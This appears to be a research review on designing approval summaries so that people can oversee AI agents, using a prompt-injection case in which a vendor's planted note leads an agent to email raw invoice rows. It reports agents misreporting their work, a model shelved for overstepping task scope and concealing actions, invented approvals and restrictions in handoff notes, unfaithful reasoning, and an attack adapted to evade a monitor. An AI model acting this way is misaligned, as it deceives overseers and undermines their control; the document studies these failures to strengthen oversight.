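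Reviewers also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and they refused more good actions. With the assumptions from the previous section's cost example and this study's approval rates and median times, the ledger costs about $0.57 more per request. It is worth the extra cost if an unwanted action would lose more than about $370. A fuller summary therefore makes sense for emailing confidential files, but probably not for every small edit.

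These numbers may not carry over to ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are malicious. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The ledger displayed the file history along with its consequence statement, so the study did not test whether a four-line logic chain would work as well by itself.

### Four principles and the monitor behind them

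Hossain and colleagues based the ledger on four design principles:

1. Quote the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer does not have to rely on memory.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the software's own record instead of the agent's paraphrase.
3. Combine the pending action and the relevant history into one statement of the effect.
4. Link every claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

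The fourth principle guards against a risk that the third creates. A reviewer who reads a clear consequence statement may stop looking at the history, so a confident mistake in the statement could lead to automation bias. The researchers assumed in their user study that every statement was correct, and they say a future study should include wrong ones.

The ledger gets its facts from a monitor that keeps its own action log. The monitor also tracks where each file came from, using this rule:

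**ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)**

A new file counts as derived from everything the agent used to make it, and from whatever those inputs were derived from. If the agent copies report.csv under another name, the copy still counts as derived from the raw invoice rows.

The rule is deliberately cautious, since the new file may contain nothing from some of its inputs. Knowing the file's inputs isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a proper file of totals would come from the same raw rows. The monitor therefore compares how the agent derived the file with the user's restriction. It returns "violation" if the action would break the restriction, "allowed" if not, and "unknown" if the monitor's record is incomplete.

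To test detection, the researchers used 120 scripted violations, made from 24 basic scenarios, and 120 matching harmless actions. The monitor detected 107 of the violations, or 89.2%. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The researchers then removed or weakened parts of the monitor to find out which ones mattered:

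| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 5 of 120 |
| Without links between files | 60.0% | 6 of 120 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 3 of 120 |
| Without the user's restriction | 37.5% | 15 of 120 |
| With an incomplete action log | 63.8% | 8 of 120 |

The monitor needs both the history and the restriction. Without the restriction, it missed most violations and raised three times as many false alerts, which suggests that a general warning about sensitive data works much less well than the user's own words.

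Any violation the monitor misses will also be missing from the consequence statement. If reviewers respond to the 13 undetected cases as they would to a conventional prompt, their unsafe approval rate would be about 28% instead of 24%. It could be higher if the absence of a warning reassures them.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor as an automatic gate, without human reviewers. They ran two small open models as agents on 120 malicious tasks each. When the software approved every request, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 runs. When the monitor blocked everything it classified as a violation or unknown, this fell to 6 and 7, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. With an incomplete action log, blocking the unknown cases reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%.

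If software can block a clear violation by itself, there is little reason to ask a person about it. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the unknown cases, with a note of the missing evidence. A reviewer might know, for instance, that the auditor had since asked for the full invoices.

### Why a reasonable process can hide an error

A summary can easily present the agent's relevant earlier steps as a story. In the invoice case, it might describe how the agent read the invoices, compiled a report and prepared an email to the auditor. Each part is true and sounds sensible, but the summary leaves out what went into the report.

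In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this problem in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company. They mostly judged finished answers instead of pending actions, but they similarly had to find errors in the agent's work.

In the first study, participants had the agent's full list of steps, with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

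The second study compared three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A text with citations linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The formats were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

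In the third study, the researchers compared a design that linked the specification to the full list of steps with the list alone. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the list alone. Overall accuracy was 77% and 73%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new design, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. One possible cause is the green check marks that appeared beside requirements the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

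These results support comparing the outcome with the user's requirements, as a logic chain does. They also suggest that it would be risky for a summary to include the line "Requirement met: summary totals only" with a green tick. It would be better to show the reviewer the facts that the tick is based on.

### Facts and arguments

An explanation can also be an argument for approval. For example, "The auditor needs report.csv to finish the review" may be true, but the reviewer can't use it to find the raw rows.

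Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates, with 25 people in each group. Participants judged a model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on what they were shown. The shares of wrong answers accepted, given below, are approximate and are derived from the study's accuracy figures.

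| What accompanied the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

An argument in favour of an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was correct or wrong. A summary of the reasoning made little difference. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences are uncertain. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

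However, explanations can also help people decide more accurately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 72.5% when the model explained its answers and 48.5% when it gave only the answers. With explanations, they also recovered from 47.5% of the model's mistakes, a higher rate than with any other kind of help in the study.

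A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the explanation, whereas Palod's participants could not check the science. An approval request can resemble either case. The reviewer can check the claim if the summary links to the entry where the agent copied the raw rows, but has to take it on trust if the summary only gives a reason to send the file.

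### Length and layout

Few studies have varied the length of a text that people must check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals whether each of 15 pieces of model-written reasoning, from 42 to 150 words long, was correct. The estimated chance of judging a flawed text correctly was 25% for short texts, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Length mattered less for correct texts, with estimates between 72% and 81%.

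This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Only seven of the texts had errors, or two to three per length group on average, so the errors in the medium-length texts may just have been easier to spot. The researchers also put every error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, whereas in the invoice case the important fact is in the history.

Hossain's results suggest that organisation matters as much as length. People decided faster with the ledger than with the log, even though the ledger contained all the log's facts plus a consequence statement. Shortening a summary to save time could instead slow reviewers down if it removes the words that connect the file to the raw rows.

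People's preferences are not a reliable guide to layout either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with planted errors. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct texts. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct texts. Each participant judged each format only once for errors, so the difference in false alarms comes to about three people and is weaker evidence than the difference in locating errors.

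A summary can be easy to read without being accurate. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that participants rated summaries as easier to follow than a model's raw reasoning, but it did not test whether participants made better decisions with the summaries.

### When the reviewer is a language model

Some products send requests to a second model before, or instead of, a person. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how a description of the work affects such reviewers. All five reviewers were language models, so the results aren't evidence about human reviewers.

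The models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either was correct or broke exactly one requirement, and when it broke one, at least one of the customer reviews shown revealed the problem. The researchers kept this evidence the same and varied the account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation. The models saw no account, a short one, a detailed one, or a detailed one with an added claim that the assistant had checked the requirement in question. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong.

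Across 4,551 judgements, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations with every version of the account. But they also rejected more of the correct ones when they saw a convincing account. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. The effect varied greatly by model. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% with the version that claimed an extra check, while the rates for two Claude models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

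Part of the problem was missing labels. In about 60% of the false rejections, the model's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated this reason and cut Qwen's false rejection rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. This suggests that each piece of evidence in an approval request should name the file, for example "copied raw rows into report.csv" instead of "copied raw rows". Even with labels, false rejections rose with more detailed accounts in three of the five models.

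Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to interpret the results. It separates how well a reviewer can tell good from bad (sensitivity, written d′) from how readily they reject (the criterion, c). If H is the share of bad items rejected and F is the share of good items rejected, then:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a lower c means more readiness to reject. With a detailed account instead of none, the models' d′ rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so the main change was that they were more ready to reject.

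The same calculation gives a different result for the people in Hossain's study. They also became more willing to refuse when the ledger replaced the conventional prompt (c fell from about 0.75 to 0.19), but they got better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8). The likely reason is that the ledger gave people new facts, while the longer accounts gave the models no new evidence about the restaurants.

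## Whether the summary matches what the agent did

Outside a study like Hossain's, nobody guarantees that the consequence statement is correct. The summary for report.csv could be clear, well organised and wrong.

### Three ways a summary can mislead

In the invoice case, a summary could fail in any of these ways:

- **It leaves something out.** "The agent read the invoices, created report.csv and is ready to email it to the auditor." Every word is true, but the raw rows are missing.
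- **It contains a false statement.** "report.csv contains summary totals only."
- **It gives a reason that did not drive the action.** "The agent included the rows because the auditor needs them." In fact, the agent was following the vendor's planted note.

Someone can detect the false statement by opening the file, and the omission by reading the whole action log. The false reason is harder to detect because a log records what the agent did, not why.

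### Who writes the summary

A product can have the acting agent or a separate model write the summary, or have ordinary software assemble it from the action log.

| Author | What it has to work from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | The user's messages, tool results and its own plans, unless compaction has removed them | It may describe the plan instead of the work, or repeat the mistake that caused the overreach |
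| Separate model | Whatever the product passes to it | It may misread the log, add things, or accept the agent's account |
| Software | Recorded calls, their details and their effects | It misses anything the log did not record, and often can't judge what the user meant |

The acting agent has the most context for writing the summary, but it is likely to make errors on the requests that should be refused. If the vendor's note has convinced the agent that the user wants the raw rows sent, the agent will probably describe the email as what the user asked for. If 10 of 1,000 requests should be refused and the summary is wrong for exactly those 10, the summaries are 99% accurate but don't help the user spot any of the requests to refuse.

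A separate model can avoid this if it never reads the agent's prose, which is why Anthropic keeps that prose from its classifier. A separate model can still make mistakes, though. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a small Claude model to list the steps that coding agents said they intended to take, then checked 171 of the listed steps by hand. Of these, 33 were not in the agent's text. Some came from a plan that the agent was only describing, and the model guessed others from the agent's description of a fix.

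Software that fills in a fixed template can't invent a step in this way. It is also fast. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built took a median of 24 milliseconds per check and made no extra calls to a language model. It detected 95% of violations visible in the call being checked and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps.

This suggests dividing the work so that software supplies the file, the recipient, the user's own words and the history, and a model writes the sentence that connects them. The agent's explanation can appear too, as long as the reviewer can tell that it came from the agent.

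### What agents left out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omissions in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, in which real developers had worked with agents on their own projects. The agents had made 355,942 tool calls. The researchers compared each agent's final message to the user with the log of its calls, using this measure:

**omission = 1 − (actions that a claim in the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)**

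Suppose the log for the invoice task has ten actions:

1. List the invoice folder
2. Open the first invoice
3. Open the second invoice
4. Open the third invoice
5. Open the vendor's note
6. Add up the totals
7. Select the raw rows
8. Write report.csv
9. Open report.csv
10. Look up the auditor's address

The agent then reports: "I read the invoices, added up the totals and created report.csv. Everything reconciles." The first three claims match actions 2, 6 and 8. The fourth describes an outcome, so it matches no action. Three of the ten actions are matched, so omission is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. "Read the invoices" covers three actions, but the method matches each claim to one action at most.

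The measure also doesn't account for importance. A report that mentioned the raw rows instead of the totals would still score 70%, though it would be far more useful to a reviewer.

Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, so they mentioned about one in eleven. Much of this is because the reports were short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A four-claim report on a 59-action session omits at least 93% of the actions even if every claim matches a different action, which is close to the observed median of 94.9%.

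The researchers also tested how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra actions. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. This is close to what the report's length allows, since correctly listing four actions out of 59 scores 0.13 and the median score was 0.14. They told the model not to add steps that an agent would plausibly have taken, so an experienced developer might infer more.

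The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report was a weak sign that this would happen.

None of this gives an error rate for approval requests. A final report covers a whole session, while a decision summary covers one pending action and should omit most of the log. A summary of the invoice email could leave out nine of the ten steps and still be excellent, as long as it included the step where the agent selected the raw rows.

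### Reports that follow the plan

An agent often states a plan before it starts, and its report may describe that plan more closely than the work. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in each of the other two:

**repair index = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log**

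For example, suppose an agent plans to read the invoices, write the totals and run a check. It reads the invoices twice and writes the totals without running the check, but reports that it did all three planned steps. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33. The index is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

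Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was zero, and 39% of reports scored above zero. Scores tended to be higher when the agent's work departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log of what the agent did.

Part of this rise follows from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the index can't be above zero. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, but a departure doesn't guarantee a positive score. The positive scores at the largest departures are therefore better evidence than the rise itself.

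Agents often departed from their plans, dropping an average of 28% of the planned steps. An agent that planned to send totals but built the file from raw rows might therefore still call the attachment "the totals".

### How often the claims are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but their method failed their own check. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. A human coder then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model classified 67% of them as supported, while the coder classified only 36% that way. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, not much better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

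Most of the errors favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the human coder had rejected, and rejected seven that the coder had accepted. The researchers report that the model found 35% of all claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from the figure. The coder found a higher share unsupported, but that rate doesn't apply to reports in general either, because the sample contained only claims that the rules could not classify.

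One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only read and searched files, without running a test. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but its log contained only file reads, three file writes and commands that display the state of the files. Both agents reported a result without taking the step that would have produced or confirmed it. A decision summary could easily contain the same kind of claim, such as "All tests pass. Release the new version?"

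OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that checks coding agents' final messages for false claims about completed actions, access to tools, verification and ongoing work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, where the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the fault ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misreporting and ran both tests without its usual instructions against misreporting. The results therefore show that the newer model is better, but not how often users get a false report.

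The improvement did not continue steadily. Later in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had overstepped the scope of its tasks and, in some tests, had not accurately disclosed its actions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to find the cause and train later versions to behave correctly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A product that relies on the agent to describe its own actions may therefore get better or worse summaries with each new model.

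### Notes that invent permissions

An agent can also write a false summary for itself and then rely on it. Yue's agent lost an instruction at compaction, when many agents write a handoff summary and continue from that instead of the full history. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the opposite problem, where summaries add permissions or restrictions that nobody gave.

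Chu ran small open models on invented office and coding tasks, each with a fixed record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one example, a manager had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the agent's handoff summary still listed it, with a condition attached. In another, the agent wrote that it needed approval to publish on an internal wiki, although the rules let it publish there without approval.

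Two copies of a Claude model read the summaries that a word-matching program had flagged. On new tasks, they confirmed the following:

| Model | Summaries with an invented restriction | Summaries with an invented approval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries the program didn't flag. Two people who checked a sample also found more cases than the Claude readers did.

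To test whether these sentences affected what the agent did, Chu restarted it from the moment of compaction with either the original summary or a version that replaced the false sentences with neutral filler. When the false sentences were invented approvals, the agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary and 7 of 120 with the filler. Chu pooled these results after seeing them, and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48.

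The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In Chu's preplanned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original and 119 with the filler, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of these agents had earlier asked about the wrong target and been refused. Removing the false restriction did not give them the right target, so they may have kept asking about the wrong one.

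Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence requiring approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205 before the change.

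The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the rates may not apply to commercial agents. But Chu cites OpenAI reports of the same problem in summaries from training runs, including one case in which the agent followed restrictions it had invented before compaction.

An invented restriction mostly wastes a reviewer's time with an unnecessary request. An invented approval is more dangerous because the agent may not ask at all, or may tell the reviewer that the user has already agreed to send the raw rows. The approval gate therefore needs to get the user's permissions, including any later withdrawal, from the original messages, not from the agent's notes.

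### Whether the stated reason drove the action

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) considers an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. A chain of thought may not meet this standard even if it reads like a record of why the model did something.

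Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning matches what it did. They add a hint that points to a particular answer, check whether the model uses it, and then look for any mention of it in the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often used the hint without mentioning it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models in the 2025 study mentioned the hint in less than 20% of cases.

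Anthropic found a related problem by tracing the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its older models. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the model sometimes made up a plausible line of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The written reasoning looked normal, and only the trace showed that it didn't match the computation.

The hint tests may overstate the problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that leaving out an influential clue can mean the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. If the missing clue is the vendor's note, this distinction matters less to a reviewer than to someone studying how models work.

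*Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that written reasoning also tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. For example, an agent adding up a long column of invoices may depend on the figures it writes down. But an agent that writes a sentence for a reviewer after choosing an action didn't need that sentence to make the choice, so the evidence for trusting it is weaker.

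Newer models can report what they did more accurately while revealing less about why. GPT-6 Astra made fewer false reports in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model also has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

A more direct test, described in *Position* (2026), is to change the factor that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the invoice agent says it included the raw rows because the auditor needs them. A tester could rerun the task with a message from the auditor saying that totals are enough. If the agent still includes the rows, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Removing the vendor's note instead would test whether the note was the cause. An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so each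 version needs several runs. This makes the method better suited to testing a product than to answering a single request.

A logic chain is safest when it connects facts instead of motives. "The agent copied raw rows into report.csv, and this email would give them to the auditor" is true whatever the agent's motive was. The reviewer can compare that statement with the user's restriction and reject the email. If the product also shows the agent's reason, it should label that reason as the agent's own and keep it apart from the recorded facts. The log can also show that the agent opened the vendor's note just before it selected the rows, which suggests that the note led to the selection but doesn't prove it.

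### Checking the summary against the log

Hossain's fourth design principle is to link each claim to a log entry. This is simple for claims about actions, since "created report.csv" can link to the call that wrote the file. For claims about outcomes, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking to the step that verified the result and marking any claim that has no such step. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning if the agent never ran the tests.

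A link can also make an unsupported claim look reliable. The agent that reported passing tests had searched through test files, so a poorly designed system could link the claim to one of those searches. Links don't reveal omissions either, because every sentence in a summary can link to the right log entry while the summary leaves out the raw rows. To find what is missing, the software has to start from the pending action and work backwards through the log, as Hossain's monitor does when it traces a file's origins.

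The second remedy is to copy the details of the call into the summary word for word, so that an address or a file name can't be changed. Copying the user's restriction word for word also avoids the invented permissions that Chu found. But reviewers can misunderstand exact details, and those in Hossain's study who saw only the exact call still approved many malicious requests.

The third is to state what evidence is missing, for example "The log does not show how the agent made report.csv." A reviewer can then open the file or refuse approval. Software can flag only the gaps it detects, so if a tool makes a change that the recorder does not capture, the log may look complete. Deliberate attacks are a further problem. An attack adapted to Hossain's monitor lowered its detection rate from 86% to 75% for violations that depended on earlier steps.

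When a check finds a false statement in a summary, removing it may work better than adding a correction. Chu planted a false approval in some handoff summaries, and agents then took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions to the summary reduced this only to 42 runs, but replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to one. People may respond differently from agents, but there is little reason to show them a sentence already known to be false.

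### Testing reviewers with wrong summaries

Hossain and colleagues call for a study of wrong summaries. It could keep the action and the log the same and vary only the summary. Some reviewers would see an accurate summary, and others would see one with a missing fact, a false statement or a misleading reason. Comparing the unsafe approval rates would show which failure does the most damage and whether links to the log help.

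The existing results allow a rough worst-case estimate. Reviewers approved 24.2% of malicious requests with an accurate ledger and 55.0% with a conventional prompt. If they approved every malicious request that had a false summary, and 24.2% of the rest, the ledger would still do better than the conventional prompt as long as fewer than about 41% of malicious requests had a false summary. The ledger would therefore keep its advantage even if random mistakes were fairly common, but not if the summaries were wrong whenever the agent went wrong.

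## What a person can judge in a few seconds

An accurate summary helps only if the reviewer has time to read it and compare it with what they wanted. Reviewers tend to pay less attention as requests pile up, but even a reviewer who gives one request their full attention can take in only a limited amount in a few seconds.

### How much a reviewer can read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds, with no time left to think about them.

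At that speed, the four versions of the invoice request would take this long to read once:

| Version | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 6 | 1.5 s |
| Exact call | 11 | 2.8 s |
| Chronological log | 38 | 9.6 s |
| Logic chain, with its closing question | 43 | 10.8 s |

In five seconds, an average reader of the logic chain gets far enough to learn that the agent copied raw rows into report.csv, but not that the next action would send the file to the auditor. A summary meant for a quick answer should therefore start with the consequence, such as "This email would send the auditor raw invoice rows", which takes about two seconds to read.

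Real requests probably take longer to read, because Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose and requests are full of file paths, addresses and commands. Busy reviewers can't just read faster. Brysbaert found no evidence that people switch between reading speeds, except when they scan a text instead of reading it. Scanning works when the reviewer knows what to look for, such as the amount of a payment. In the invoice case, they would have to know to look for the word "raw".

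In experiments, people take longer than five seconds to decide, but not always by much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with a conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 actions, or about 7.9 seconds each.

These two figures are not comparable, because one is a median and the other is based on a mean, which a few slow participants can raise. The requests in Hossain's study were also harder to judge than the plainly worded everyday actions in Yan's.

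Neither figure shows how long a good decision takes. Hossain's participants approved 55% of malicious requests with the conventional prompt. They did better with the interfaces they spent longer on, but those also gave them more information, so the extra time may not be the reason.

### Deciding under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of time pressure by giving people the same kind of puzzle with and without a timer. In the larger of two online experiments, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. They had to work out the best medicine from each alien's list of symptoms and its own set of rules.

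Most participants also got a recommendation from an AI, with a short reason. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though they could carry on after it ran out. Each answer scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one.

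| | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer | Average score | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When participants saw the advice first, the timer nearly halved how long they took and barely changed their average score. But with the timer, they followed bad advice much more often. The average score probably stayed about the same because the AI was usually right, so relying on it more also produced more correct answers.

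An approval request also shows the reviewer the agent's proposal before they form their own view. Most agents' proposals are acceptable far more often than this AI's advice was, which makes the harm from hurrying even harder to notice. For example, if 5 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and hurrying only raises the share of these that the reviewer approves from 41% to 59%, the reviewer approves about one more unsafe action. Their overall accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points.

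If hurrying also saves 35 seconds per request, as it did with the puzzles, the reviewer gains almost ten hours. If the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, hurrying is worthwhile unless an unsafe action costs more than about $650. Rushing through low-stakes requests may therefore be sensible, but rushing through requests that involve confidential files would be expensive.

The effect was weaker in Swaroop's other experiment, where 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who saw the advice first followed bad advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was likely weaker in part because people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. If reviewers behave the same way, giving them more time later may not slow them down.

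*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) attributes the influence of AI advice to anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it as they think. Someone who stops thinking early therefore stays close to that answer. In the paper's experiments, more time helped people move away from the AI's answer and use their own knowledge.

More time can also make people rely more on an AI. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make their final decision.

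The two results are consistent if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer came first. Cao's participants started with their own answer, whereas someone reviewing an approval request starts with the agent's proposal. This may not be the whole explanation, because Swaroop's participants followed slightly more bad advice under time pressure even when they had answered first, though that increase was small enough to be chance.

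### Experts with a ten-second countdown

An experiment in medicine used a time limit closer to what a reviewer might spend on an approval. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants first worked without AI, and two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

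The AI helped overall. Under the countdown, participants' estimates were off by an average of 12.2 percentage points with the AI and 15.3 without it. But in 38 of 560 judgements, or 7%, a participant whose estimate had been on the correct side of an important 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side.

Half of these 38 reversals happened under the countdown, so time pressure did not seem to make them more common. But with so few cases, the study could have missed a change of about four percentage points in either direction. The estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points in the reversals under time pressure and 19.4 points in the others, but this difference could also be chance.

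Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the AI:

**reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)**

For example, someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

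Some of this measured reliance may be inconsistency. The formula ignores direction, so someone who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI, would still score 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25. Even without advice, people may give a different estimate two weeks later, and a countdown could make their estimates less consistent. A separate analysis that accounts for direction showed a similar pattern, with the weight on the AI's estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

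If a reviewer can only answer yes or no, a small increase in reliance on the agent's proposal would matter mainly in close cases, where it could turn a refusal into an approval.

### When an explanation is worth checking

Researchers disagree about whether explanations protect people from bad advice. In work that Hossain and colleagues cite, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make it easier to check the answer than to do the task.

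Both results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They can accept the answer, check it using the explanation, or do the task themselves. If checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task, accepting the answer is still the easiest option, and the explanation may make it feel safer.

Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that one action in 200 is unwanted, a check always reveals it, and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. If an unwanted action would cost $50, the expected loss per action is 25 cents, which pays for 15 seconds of checking. If it would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $10, which pays for ten minutes.

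An explanation that cuts checking time from a minute to ten seconds would therefore make checking worthwhile in the $50 case. Checking was already worthwhile in the $2,000 case, so the explanation would only save time there. Someone who wouldn't bear the loss has less reason to check in either case.

On this account, a logic chain should help in the invoice case. The reviewer would only need to compare the two linked log entries with "summary totals only", rather than search the log or work out where the contents of report.csv came from.

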